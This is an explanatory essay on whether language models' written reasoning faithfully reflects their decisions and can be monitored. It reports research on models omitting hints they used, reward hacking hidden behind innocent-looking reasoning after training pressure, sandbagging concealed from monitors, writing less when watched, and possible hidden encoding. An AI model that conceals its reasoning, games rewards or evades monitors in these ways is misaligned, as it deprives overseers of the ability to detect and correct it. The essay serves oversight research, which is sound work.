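Readers worried most about a result on model size. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* compares how often models with 810 million to 175 billion weights change their answers when they write no reasoning. On seven of the eight question sets, the model with 13 billion weights changed its answers more often than the largest model did, and on six it changed them more often than any other model. Smaller models got little or no benefit from writing out their reasoning, probably because they weren't capable enough to use it.

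However, a change of answer is a poor measure of faithfulness when a model does well both with and without reasoning. If a question has only one right answer, the model's answer can change only if at least one of its two answers is wrong. A model with accuracy *a* without reasoning and *b* with it can therefore change its answer on at most (1 − *a*) + (1 − *b*) of the questions.

On ARC Easy, the largest model scored 96% both with and without its written reasoning, so at most about 8% of its answers could change, however faithful the reasoning was. Seeing fewer than 10% change is therefore almost no evidence about faithfulness. On OpenBookQA the limit is 34%, and still fewer than 10% changed, so the model does seem to have relied little on its reasoning there. On AQuA the same calculation gives more than 100%, so it sets no limit.

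Larger models are usually more accurate, and higher accuracy lowers the limit. So the fall between 13 billion and 175 billion weights could mean that larger models write less faithful reasoning, or only that the same questions are easier for them.

The researchers used addition to vary difficulty without changing the type of task, asking models to add 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers of two or three digits each. When asked for 95 + 86 + 98 + 42 + 16 + 63 + 58 + 34, the largest model added the numbers in pairs to get 181, 140, 79 and 92, then gave the correct total of 492. Larger models depended less on these written steps for any given sum, and each model depended more on them as the sums got harder. The researchers concluded that people who need faithful reasoning may have to use a less capable model than the best available, especially for easy tasks.

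### Answering the parts separately

Ought had expected a model's reasoning to be more trustworthy if each step ran in its own context. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested this with a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3, on 300 questions from each of four datasets.

One question is whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. The model splits this into two subquestions, one for each band's formation year. It then answers each in a fresh context without the original question, and gets 1996 and 2004. In a final run, the model receives the original question and both answers, and chooses yes. If a user had added that they thought the answer was no, that remark would not have been in the context where the model worked out when Paramore formed.

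Radhakrishnan and colleagues call this *factored decomposition*. They compared it with ordinary chain of thought and with an intermediate method in which the model writes the same kind of subquestions and their answers in one continuous text. Every method used worked examples in the prompt.

| | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one text | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
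| Accuracy | 79.7% | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | – | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer (percentage points) | 16.6 | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

In the last row, with ordinary chain of thought, a user's wrong suggestion lowered the model's accuracy more than it did when the model answered directly. The researchers never found the suggestion mentioned in the reasoning, so an overseer reading it would not have known that the user's opinion had determined the answer.

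Answering the subquestions in separate contexts cut the loss by more than half. It could not remove the loss entirely, because the model still sees the suggestion when it chooses the subquestions and when it draws the conclusion, where it can ignore any subanswer that doesn't fit the suggestion.

Factored decomposition was more faithful than chain of thought but 4.2 points less accurate. Chain of thought had improved on direct answers by 6.3 points, so factored decomposition kept only a third of that improvement. On OpenBookQA it scored 85.7%, which was worse than answering directly. Some subquestions made no sense without the original question, and the model sometimes asked them again and failed again. Radhakrishnan and colleagues thought that training a model to split questions might reduce the loss of accuracy, but they had only tried prompting.

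Putting the subquestions in one continuous text made the model more responsive to mistakes but also more suggestible. The paper weights all its measures equally, which ranks this method above ordinary chain of thought. A co-author later acknowledged that other weights could reverse the order.

Numbers from these studies are also hard to compare. When Radhakrishnan and colleagues made A the right answer in every example, chain of thought lost 1.2 points, compared with 4.7 in Turpin's experiment. They suggested several reasons, including different models and prompts. The most important was that two of their question sets had only two options, so leaving out questions whose answer really was A removed half of each set.

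### The dispute of July 2023

Lanham announced the two Anthropic papers together on 18 July 2023, in fairly hopeful terms. Lanham suggested that Turpin's results might have led people to think chains of thought were always unfaithful, but that the new experiments showed they could be quite faithful for some combinations of task and model size.

One reader thought this missed the main point, which is that people care about faithfulness because they want to catch a model that is trying to deceive them. The largest models will probably deceive most dangerously. Almost everyone will use the best model they can get, so advice to pick a smaller one is of little use. The reader also warned that if a test for deception relies on the chain of thought, larger models may appear to become more honest when in fact their text has become less informative.

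The first answer to this was that overseers should not trust the text blindly. They could measure its faithfulness on the task at hand and, if the largest model did badly, refuse to use it where the stakes were high. This might suit an alignment researcher at an AI company who would accept a weaker model to get reasoning they can check, but it would not protect anyone from a competitor who used the stronger model without checkable reasoning.

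The papers' defenders also argued that hard tasks would keep forcing models to rely on their written reasoning. On some of the sums, even the largest model showed no loss of faithfulness, and people give models harder work as the models improve. Deceptive alignment may take more serial steps than doing the task alone. If so, a model that needs written reasoning for the task would need it even more for the deception.

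The experimental support for this argument is thin. A model depended more on its written working when sums were longer, but that doesn't show that deception is harder than the task the model is doing. A habit of misleading people might be easy to carry out. The person who made the argument said that it depended on the result holding for other tasks.

One author agreed with much of the criticism. They thought the experiments showed that the evidence for faithfulness gets weaker as models grow, partly because of how the measure works, but didn't clearly show that faithfulness itself falls. Still, deleting the written reasoning made less difference in larger models, so any safety case that relied on the reasoning causing the answer was no longer very convincing. The author preferred tests like Turpin's, which depend less on the model making mistakes, and pointed out that models near the frontier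 had already done badly on those.

Less than a year after Lanham proposed externalized reasoning oversight, the author wrote that the results together gave "a pretty discouraging picture of standard CoT as a mechanism for oversight". The next step would be to find training methods that gave better guarantees, but the author could not promise further experiments because the teams behind all three papers had been moving away from this work, "for good reason I think".

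Other readers tried to separate the effect of size from that of skill. One suggested stopping the training of large models early, once they were only as good as small ones, and comparing the two. Someone replied that in practice people care about size only because it is a proxy for the best model they can train. That seems right for an overseer, who has to deal with a large and skilful model whether its size or its skill makes its text less useful.

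Akash Wasil, who had interviewed Lanham about her proposal, objected to the papers' suggestion that chain of thought can be faithful in carefully chosen circumstances. As far as he could tell, the tests could detect unfaithful reasoning but could not confirm that reasoning was faithful. This is a fair reading of the experiments, because a model that changes its answer when someone cuts its text is using the text but may still be leaving out something that influenced the answer.

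### Hints that reasoning models use and don't mention

Reasoning models made the subject important again, and Chen and colleagues (2025) returned to Turpin's method. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured A. Another hid the answer in what looked like the question's metadata. A more troubling one was a message stating that the model had gained unauthorized access to the system. The message included the answer and left the model to decide whether to use it.

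The researchers confirmed that the models were using the hints, then checked how often their reasoning mentioned them. On average, Claude's reasoning mentioned the hints 25% of the time and R1's 39%. For the class of hints that included the one about unauthorized access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Chains of thought that omitted the hints were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned them, so the models weren't leaving the hints out to be brief.

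Models also disclosed their use of hints less often on harder questions. This is consistent with the claim that hard tasks force a model to rely on its text, because a hint removes the difficulty. However hard the question is, a model given a hint that the answer is C can copy it without any reasoning. If it does, the long argument it writes for C did not produce the answer. Anthropic acknowledged that none of the tasks was difficult enough to require a chain of thought, and that on harder ones a model might be unable to avoid mentioning its true reasoning.

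Chen and colleagues tried to raise disclosure by training Claude on difficult mathematics and programming problems, rewarding only correct results. They hoped that a model that made more use of its text would also report its reasons more fully. Disclosure at first rose by 63% of its starting level on MMLU and by 41% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. It then levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA, despite much more training.

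In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. This imitates *reward hacking*, in which a model earns its reward through a flaw in the training setup instead of doing the task. The model learned to take the hinted answer more than 99% of the time, but in over half of the setups it mentioned using the hints less than 2% of the time. One example is a medical question about which of four things increases the risk of cancer. When a hint points to fish, the model argues at length that fish is the answer and never mentions the hint.

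A commenter on *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* saw some good news in these results because R1 mentioned each of the six kinds of hint at least 9% of the time, while V3, an earlier DeepSeek model, reached that level for only four. The commenter was more worried about future models that could do much more reasoning without readable text.

Even if a model mentions a hint in only 9% of the answers that used it, reading its reasoning can help an overseer learn whether it has a bad habit. If each answer is independent, an overseer who reads 25 answers that used the hint has about a 90% chance (1 − 0.91²⁵) of seeing at least one mention. But a 9% rate is nearly useless against a model that needs to misbehave only once. The answers also may not be independent, since whatever keeps a model from mentioning a hint in one answer may keep it from doing so in the next.

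### From faithfulness to monitorability

Tests that cut the text and tests that plant a hint measure different parts of Lanham's standard, so they can give different results for the same answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) takes answers that a hint test has classed as unfaithful, replaces the entire chain of thought with "...", and leaves the hint in the prompt. If the model's answer changes, the paper counts the original reasoning as faithful by this measure, even though that reasoning never mentioned the hint.

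Suppose the hint points to C, and the model writes a paragraph in favour of C without mentioning the hint. Without the paragraph, the model would have chosen D. The paragraph helped cause the answer, but because it omits the hint that led the model towards C, it is little help to someone trying to catch models that use information they shouldn't have.

The paper's title is a response to *Cot Is Not Explainability*, which urged people not to treat a chain of thought as a sufficient explanation without further checks, such as interventions on the model's activations. Both papers can be right, because the written reasoning may contribute to an answer without fully explaining it.

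The word *faithfulness* had itself become confusing. In *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, nostalgebraist wrote that much of the literature used it for a narrower property, that the answer depends only on the chain of thought. This property is neither necessary nor sufficient for the text to reflect the model's actual thinking. A model might add two numbers internally and describe the method accurately, but produce its answer without using the description. Another might depend entirely on its text because the text contains a private code.

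METR turned to the more practical standard of monitorability in August 2025. It agreed that nobody can take everything in a chain of thought at face value, but thought people were wrong to conclude that the text was useless for monitoring.

Monitorability is also easier to measure, at least for behaviour that researchers can recognise by other means. They collect cases in which they already know whether the model misbehaved, give the text to a monitor, and count how many bad cases it catches and how many innocent ones it flags. They don't have to know how the network reached its decision, which was unknown in all three studies from 2023.

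OpenAI did something like this while training one of its reasoning models. According to *CoT Monitoring*, GPT-4o could effectively monitor a far more capable model for reward hacking by reading its chain of thought. Even GPT-4o-mini, a weaker programmer, caught some of it. Monitoring during training also revealed flaws in the training tasks that people could fix. OpenAI described this as an initial experiment, but it supports Lanham's hope that the tools used to read the text could be simpler than the model that writes it.

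A monitor could catch reward hacking at OpenAI, yet the model in Chen and colleagues' experiment hardly ever mentioned it. The results most likely differ because the hacks were different. Copying a hinted letter takes no planning, whereas finding and exploiting a flaw in a programming task usually takes several steps, which a model is more likely to write down. Neither result applies to reward hacking in general. A high monitorability score holds only for the behaviour, model and monitor tested, and a developer has to measure it again when any of them changes.

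Measurements of this kind also miss some misbehaviour. Korbak and colleagues acknowledged this and recommended investing in monitoring alongside existing safety methods. OpenAI combines monitoring with safety training, behavioural tests and automated review of the code its agents write.

Researchers have also begun to measure whether models can control what they write in their reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treats this difficulty as reassuring, because a model that can't control its text will find it hard to hide a plan from a reader. But a model can also leave out a reason without trying to. If a hint leads it to answer C and it writes only about the merits of C, the overseer doesn't learn about the hint, even though the model may not be hiding anything.

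## Would training and competition keep the reasoning readable?

Developers replace their models often, and written reasoning that is worth reading in one model may be much less useful in the next. In 2022, Fabien Roger and Gwern, the writer who keeps the reading list on step-by-step prompting, both had reasons to think that a language model's reasoning would start out readable, but both expected later training to spoil its readability.

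### Why models begin in a human language

In *pretraining*, the first stage of its training, a language model learns to predict text that people mostly wrote for other people. All its knowledge comes from this text, and predicting text is the only task it has been trained on. Human language is therefore the easiest medium for it to work in. To reason in a private notation, it would also have to learn the notation, and pretraining provides no incentive to do so.

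*By Default, GPTs Think In Plain Sight* (Roger, 2022) argues that a model that has only learned to predict text can use only the patterns in that text, and that people write very little that others can't follow if they try hard. To conceal its reasoning, the model would need a motive and a method. Working these out would take many serial steps, which it would have to write down where an overseer could see them. Roger acknowledged that some writing on the internet hides its meaning, but thought it was too rare to matter.

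One commenter doubted that human-like text would always be clear to the people checking it. A model imitating an ecologist might write about returning species to their population levels from before humans existed, and many poorly paid reviewers might not notice that this meant killing almost everyone. The commenter also suspected that ideas more complicated than any person's would be written in denser jargon than any person uses. A team of linguists and AI experts could check every sentence, but the commenter wondered how useful such a slow system would be. Someone later replied that expert checking, though imperfect, could be an important layer of defence for AIs that can speed up alignment research without being vastly smarter than people.

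### What the reward pays for

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce whatever earns a reward. Roger and Gwern worried about reinforcement learning from human feedback. Gwern pointed out that human raters like answers that are both short and correct. When asked for 42 × 42, GPT-3 could reach 1,764 by writing out the multiplication, but if it answered immediately, it would probably get it wrong.

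The raters do not care how the model gets its answer. They would approve of a short, correct reply just as much if its wording also carried some of the working in a form that only the model could use. Gwern concluded that training would favour *hidden encoding*, or steganography, in which ordinary-looking text carries information that a human reader cannot see. He thought people should probably assume that this, or something stranger, would emerge within a few years.

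He also called it a tragedy of the commons. Models' outputs end up on the internet, where other developers collect them as training data, so one company's failure to prevent hidden encoding could affect everyone's models. Roger had the same worry, and the only remedy he knew was to keep all text from models trained with human feedback out of the training data, even text that looked harmless.

Developers train reasoning models mainly by rewarding correct final answers. A reader of Lanham's 2022 proposal predicted that such rewards would make the words in the reasoning drift from their usual meanings. The model would benefit from packing more information into each token than people do, and from using concepts that people have no words for, such as faint correlations among many facts. Developers could penalise the model for departing from ordinary English, but that might only make its reasoning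 look ordinary.

*On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* compares this drift with the history of English. Modern readers can't understand King Alfred's English, although every generation since could talk to its parents and children. By contrast, nobody has to understand a chain of thought for its answer to be right. The essay quotes OpenAI's o3 writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" while deciding to lie about scientific data. The model also apparently used "watchers" to mean human overseers and "fudge" to mean sabotage.

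So the reader's prediction was at least partly right. But the same essay reports that OpenAI's next models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, wrote increasingly readable reasoning, which suggests that the company deliberately corrected the problem. The reasoning of Anthropic's and Google's models stayed largely in plain English.

### The legibility penalty

Making a model work through steps that people can read may make it worse at its job. The reader who predicted the drift called this the *legibility penalty* and explained that many decisions are easier to make than to justify. For example, an experienced mechanic may know from an engine's sound which part is worn but be unable to explain how they know. A mechanic who could act only on reasons they could write down would miss some faults.

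Another reader agreed that this was the main concern. Adding a human-readable component to a system often helps for a while, but in the long run a bigger system trained end to end tends to perform better. The same reader saw some hope in mathematics and programming, where people already write down their reasoning. Success in such fields might be enough to transform the economy, since so much work now happens online and in text. A model controlling a nuclear fusion reactor would perform much worse if it had to explain every adjustment in words, but AI's successes had not been in physical control.

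That reply looks fairly good four years later. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that current methods generally improve abilities that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to quantify. Mathematics and programming are easy to measure because software can check many of the answers. But a model can write a readable proof even if the reasoning it used to find the proof is unreadable. This doesn't matter to a mathematician, who can check the proof on its own, but it is a problem for an overseer who wants to know what else the model was considering.

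OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes a "monitorability tax", the extra computation needed when a developer replaces a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at greater length. The smaller model can do equally well and is easier to monitor. A company that values oversight can accept the extra computation, but its competitors do not have to.

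### Choose two

Gwern thought the penalty would eventually become too large for developers to accept. In his view, a model can't be superhuman at a task and also produce a written record that both shows what actually caused its decisions and makes sense to people.

His example was a chess endgame table, which lists the best move for every possible position with a few pieces on the board. The table plays perfectly, but it has far too many positions for any short explanation to cover. An exact record of how the table chooses a move will mean little to a chess player. Saying that the rook needs to get into play is easy to understand, but that is not how the table chose the move. The other option is to use a weaker player whose stated reasons are its real ones.

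Gwern expected models to reason more like people as they approached human ability and less like people once they passed it. He noted that DeepMind's Go programs chose the same moves as human experts more often as they improved, then less often once they surpassed the experts. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) similarly predicts a problem only at very high levels of ability, where reasoning that people can follow holds the model back.

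Someone replied that developers could do without superhuman ability for now. A human-level system with an accurate, readable record could still do a lot of AI safety research, and would be better than the alternatives. Roger's plan in 2022 was much the same. The person who replied admitted that it was scary to rely on companies choosing not to build superhuman systems, or on someone forbidding them to, though neither seemed impossible.

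Chess endgames may also make the trade-off look harsher than it is. The table has no structure that a person could learn, but a superhuman mathematician might find proofs that nobody else could and still explain them to other mathematicians. How soon developers have to choose therefore depends on the task. Gwern's claim is strongest for tasks where skill consists of weighing thousands of small considerations at once.

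### Penalising the thoughts an overseer can see

Lanham warned that fine-tuning a model on approved reasoning could amount to optimising against the method overseers use to check the model. Suppose a model has 100 ways of cheating and mentions 95 of them in its reasoning. If developers penalise every mention, the model may give up some of the 95, but it may also keep using others without mentioning them. It will also keep earning rewards for the 5 it never mentioned. At the end of training, the monitor will find no cheating, just as it would if the model had become honest.

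Baker and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in 2025, according to *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning*. They rewarded a model for completing programming tasks, and it sometimes made a task look complete without doing the work. The researchers caught about 60% of the most widespread tricks when they looked only at the code, and 95% when they also read the chain of thought. When they then penalised the model for reasoning about cheating, it learned to write innocent-looking reasoning and continued to cheat.

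This is good evidence for Lanham's warning, at least for a model that can get more reward by cheating. It also shows why she preferred filtering, which doesn't change the model's training. But even filtering may put some pressure on the text. Developers who see a bad plan in the reasoning are likely to change the training data or the prompt, so they will fix the problems that appear there and leave the others. After enough rounds, most of the remaining problems will be ones the text doesn't reveal.

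### Would the same happen to interpretability tools?

There is no obvious reason to think that training against interpretability tools is safe, though if it were, these tools would have a large advantage over reading text. If developers penalise a model whenever a probe detects deception in its activations, the model can avoid the penalty either by no longer planning to deceive people or by representing its plans in a form that the probe doesn't recognise.

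Lanham's own proposal has this difficulty. She suggested training a model until a second network could no longer predict its answer from its early activations. The trained model might compute its answer as it writes, or it might still compute the answer early but represent it differently.

Interpretability does have one advantage here, because whatever guides a model's actions has to be somewhere in its activations, even a plan simple enough to carry out without writing it down. Overseers who suspect that a probe has stopped working could therefore train another if they have enough labelled examples, whereas rereading the text would not reveal a plan the model never wrote down. But they would first need a reason to suspect the probe, and a probe that has stopped working gives the same output as a working one that has found nothing.

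The sensible rule for both methods is to keep the monitor's findings out of the reward. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI monitors its training runs first with probes, then with other models that examine the reasoning and tool use. If OpenAI changes its training in response to what the probes flag, the probes will come under the same gradual pressure as the text.

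### A rule against grading the reasoning

OpenAI had adopted such a rule for chains of thought when it began building reasoning models, so that training would give the models no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in their reasoning. Pachocki says OpenAI hid o1-preview's reasoning from users mainly to protect it from pressure to look acceptable. A secondary aim was to prevent other companies from training their own models on it.

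The rule has proved hard to keep. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI uses language models to score records of the model's work. In some of the training for recent models, these graders accidentally scored records that included the chain of thought. OpenAI's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis* says the company fixed the mistake and found no clear evidence of reduced monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with the analysis.

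*Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary from September 2026, says that Anthropic reported a similar accident. The commentary notes that Claude models used to have much more control over their written reasoning than OpenAI's models did, and suggests that the accident may be the reason. If this guess is right, mistakes of this kind can do lasting damage.

Training can also affect the reasoning even when no grader sees it. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* describes two ways this *feedback spillover* can happen. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so a model that learns not to mention cheating in its answers may stop mentioning it in its reasoning too. And what a model writes in its reasoning tends to reappear in its answer, so penalising a subject in the answer also discourages reasoning that mentions it. The model may keep cheating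 in either case. It is unclear whether this indirect pressure could lead to hidden encoding.

Pachocki adds that the line between reasoning and output is blurring. Modern agents use tools and exchange messages with people and other AIs while they reason. Developers have to supervise many of those exchanges, so they can't leave everything before the final answer unsupervised.

Until early 2026, none of this seemed to have done much harm. OpenAI's December 2025 study found that reinforcement learning did little damage on average, and in March 2026 OpenAI was still reassured by how poorly its models could control what they wrote. Roger had expected reinforcement learning to make the text opaque, but that looked too pessimistic.

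### GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) said the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to write anything incriminating in its chain of thought and better at controlling what it wrote. OpenAI's longer technical report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), gives the measurements, some of which come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models.

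| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys an instruction about how to write its reasoning (OpenAI, reasoning of 750–1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Obeys such an instruction (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Length of competition maths problem it solves half the time without written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Deliberately wrong answers that a monitor catches from the reasoning, when the model has orders to hide them (OpenAI) | nearly 100% | under 11% |

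The instructions in the first two rows were mostly harmless, such as writing only in lowercase letters. They matter because a model that can follow them may also be able to keep a plan out of its text. The third row is relevant to Roger's argument because it measures how much the model can do before it has to write anything. AISI warned that the figure for Astra might be too high because some of the problems could have been in its training data.

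In the last row, OpenAI told both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, and both underperformed to the same extent. OpenAI concluded that if Astra deliberately and secretly underperformed, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Astra hid its intentions this well only when OpenAI told it to. When OpenAI only told it that a monitor was reading its reasoning, the monitor caught it about as often as before.

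In a different test, though, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy system, and knowing that its chain of thought was being monitored was enough to make Astra write much less. A monitor that read only the chain of thought then missed some of the attacks, but one that also saw Astra's actions caught all of them.

OpenAI also studied the case where nobody encourages the model to hide anything. It used the tests from *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues. In these tests, a second model, the monitor, reads the first model's reasoning and answers a question about what the first model did. The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

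Astra scored lower than Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Much of the overall difference came from Astra writing less reasoning, and sometimes none. When it wrote at length, most of the gap closed, except in two tests. One of these used health questions in which a patient's opinion influenced the answers. Astra's reasoning there gave a plausible justification other than the patient's opinion, much as the models in Turpin's experiment had done in 2023.

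OpenAI found no sign of hidden encoding. It asked Astra to secretly solve difficult mathematics problems while doing an ordinary programming job. Astra could solve these problems only by writing out 1,000 tokens or more. It solved them, but a monitor that could see everything detected this every time. So the failure that Gwern expected has not appeared in these tests. The text did become less informative, but because the model needed to write less of it.

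OpenAI inferred from this that Astra's ability to evade monitors may be largely limited to tasks that require no written reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* disputes this, because a model could write out the innocent parts of a harmful task and do the incriminating parts without writing them down. In the same way, a revolutionary who knows that the secret police will read their notebook can still use it for train times. The maths test doesn't rule out this strategy, because any written working on the secret problem was itself suspicious.

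Reading the reasoning can even make a monitor worse. In a simulation that AISI ran later in the year, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken a rule. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), the reviewer missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's report on the test did not give the number of records or explain the result. A plausible justification may have persuaded the reviewer that nothing was wrong, especially as both models came from the same family. By contrast, reading the reasoning in Baker's experiment cut the misses to an eighth.

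### Why the reasoning became less informative

OpenAI was fairly confident that no significant direct grading of the reasoning had caused the change, and quite confident that Astra's architecture had not made it better at controlling its text. Astra makes limited use of latent reasoning, but Pachocki said the depth of its computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He gave three reasons for the general trend: reasoning has become mixed with communication that developers must supervise, models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining has made them much more capable without written reasoning.

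*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that growing ability can't be the whole explanation. Its estimate, based on Astra's general ability, was that the model could solve maths problems of about five to nine minutes without writing, but AISI measured 30.9 minutes. Earlier OpenAI models also got worse at controlling their text during reinforcement learning, while Astra got better. The commentary suggests that the cause was some accidental pressure, or pretraining data full of discussions about monitoring chains of thought. It says it would be better if OpenAI were wrong, because a mistake in training would be easier to fix than a consequence of intelligence.

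A broader OpenAI study published in November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), found that better text prediction in pretraining and certain changes to architecture can let models do more without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase models' control over what they write. OpenAI called both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expected models to become harder to monitor as they became more intelligent.

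These findings only partly match what Roger and Gwern expected. Both had warned about reinforcement learning and text from other models, but they expected the harm to be hidden encoding. Neither blamed better pretraining, and Roger had relied on it to keep the text readable. It may well do so, but it also reduces how much the model has to write, so avoiding reinforcement learning would not have been enough to preserve his safe human-level systems indefinitely.

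### What competitors might do

Shorter reasoning costs less to generate and gets the answer to the user sooner, so a company has a commercial reason to prefer models that write less. If it spends more to keep the text informative, a rival can offer the same ability at a lower price. The company bears the extra cost, but part of the benefit of monitoring goes to people who aren't its customers.

That is why news of Astra's architecture alarmed people who accepted that it had done little harm so far. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several AI safety experts feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.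 Korbak and colleagues had already asked developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability.

OpenAI says it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that its models' good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. It has not said what the limit is, so outsiders can't tell whether a future model exceeds it. They can at least measure the trend, because OpenAI has released many of its monitorability tests for other developers to use and has added results for several older models to its reports.

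The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported in December 2026 that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening. The previous month, on 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending a team of six for four months to examine whether training gave models an incentive to work against their developers, and whether the reasoning behind such behaviour would be detectable. Apollo will publish its conclusions. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

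## How were the two approaches meant to check each other, and have they done so?

When a model's written reasoning becomes less informative, as GPT-6 Astra's did, an overseer needs something to compare it with. The model's internals are the obvious choice because they must contain whatever guides its behaviour. In 2022, however, a reader of Lanham's proposal suspected that the comparison would be as hard as interpretability itself.

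### The circularity objection

The reader thought that confirming that a model's written reasoning shows all of its thinking might be equivalent to solving the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), and asked whether Lanham's problem was any easier.

Latent knowledge is knowledge that a model has but does not reveal. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* explains that nobody has a surefire way to find out what a trained model believes, so people can't be sure of recovering knowledge that only the model has. Paul Christiano's research organisation ARC set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, using an imaginary building called the SmartVault. An AI runs the building's defences to protect a diamond, which the owners watch through a camera. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the owners see nothing wrong, although the AI may have detected the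 theft.

The owners could train the AI to answer questions about the diamond by rewarding answers that match what they know. But whenever the camera is accurate, an AI that reports what it knows will give the same answers as one that reports what the owners would believe from the camera. The answers differ only when the camera misleads, and then the owners will reward the wrong one. Written reasoning raises the same difficulty. A model that writes its real reasons may produce text similar to that of a model that writes reasons people find convincing, and someone who can only read the text may be unable to tell them apart.

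Lanham thought that experiments could replace some of this understanding. In another comment on the post, she wrote that she cared mostly about the causal structure of the reasoning, meaning that each step should depend on the others in the right way. Researchers could corrupt some of the tokens in the chain of thought or some of the model's activations and see what happened. She compared this to ROME, a 2022 study of where language models store facts. Its researchers disturbed a model's representation of "the Space Needle" until it no longer placed the tower in Seattle, then restored the original activations one location at a time to see which brought back the answer.

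In 2023, Lanham and colleagues corrupted the model's written reasoning and showed that on some tasks its answers depended on that reasoning. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) describes how the format of the reasoning can distort such experiments. Suppose a solution ends with "so the answer is 9", and researchers change a number halfway through. The model may ignore the change and copy the 9, which makes the earlier step look useless even if it originally led to the 9. Lanham's test avoided this version of the problem because the model rewrote everything after the inserted mistake.

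Corrupting activations can reveal influences that bypass the text. Take the company that asks a model which of two applicants to interview. After the model has written a comparison of their experience, researchers could replace the activations for the applicants' names with those from a run with different names. If the model then chooses the other applicant, the names were affecting the choice in a way the comparison doesn't show. To find out whether the names also influenced the comparison, researchers would have to replace the activations before the model began writing.

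Lanham had a good answer to the claim that researchers must solve interpretability before they can test the text, because neither experiment requires anyone to trace a circuit. But the reader was right that these experiments can't show that a text is complete, since researchers can only test names they already suspect.

Lanham had partly conceded this in her post. She expected that developing better tests might resemble ARC's work on ELK, in which one person proposes a method and another looks for a case where it would fail. She also thought a sophisticated model might anticipate and evade the tests, and that giving it fewer layers might ease that worry.

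### Dividing the work

Neither Lanham nor Roger published a plan for combining the two approaches, but their proposals state some ways of dividing the work and imply others.

One stated way for the two approaches to check each other is through Lanham's experiments on activations, which use a model's internals to help verify its written reasoning. She also proposed using the internals to shape that reasoning, by training the model against a second network that tries to guess the answer from the model's early activations. She adapted this from a technique for censoring what a network represents. She described it only in words, but as a formula, training would minimise *T* − *λA*, where *T* is the model's error, *A* is the second network's error, and *λ* sets how much weight *A* gets. The model does best when it answers correctly and its early activations don't reveal the answer.

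Lanham was concerned about the choice of training data, because a model that has learned to work through its training questions in text might still answer other kinds of question without writing out its reasoning.

In 2022, Roger proposed a different division, in which people would use early, readable models for research on aligning less readable ones. He did not say that this research would be interpretability, but it is a natural candidate, and by 2023 OpenAI's researchers were already using GPT-4 to explain GPT-2's neurons. In that case, people would rely on reading the early models' text for safety while those models built tools for looking inside their successors. But a readable model might sabotage the tools without its overseers noticing.

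Roger's limit on serial steps suggests another way to divide the work, though he did not spell it out. If a model can't make a long plan without writing, interpretability researchers only have to rule out dangerous thinking within a single forward pass, and people or monitoring models can read the rest. The visible tokens are a natural boundary between the two jobs because, as Korbak noted in his talk, they are the only route from a late layer back to an earlier one.

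This is a much smaller task than explaining the whole model, but still a large one. A model that writes 10,000 tokens makes 10,000 forward passes, and any of them could contain a short, harmful decision. The division also assumes that the text carries no hidden messages. Such messages could carry a plan from one pass to the next without the reader noticing, and researchers would then have to trace it through the model's internals across the whole sequence.

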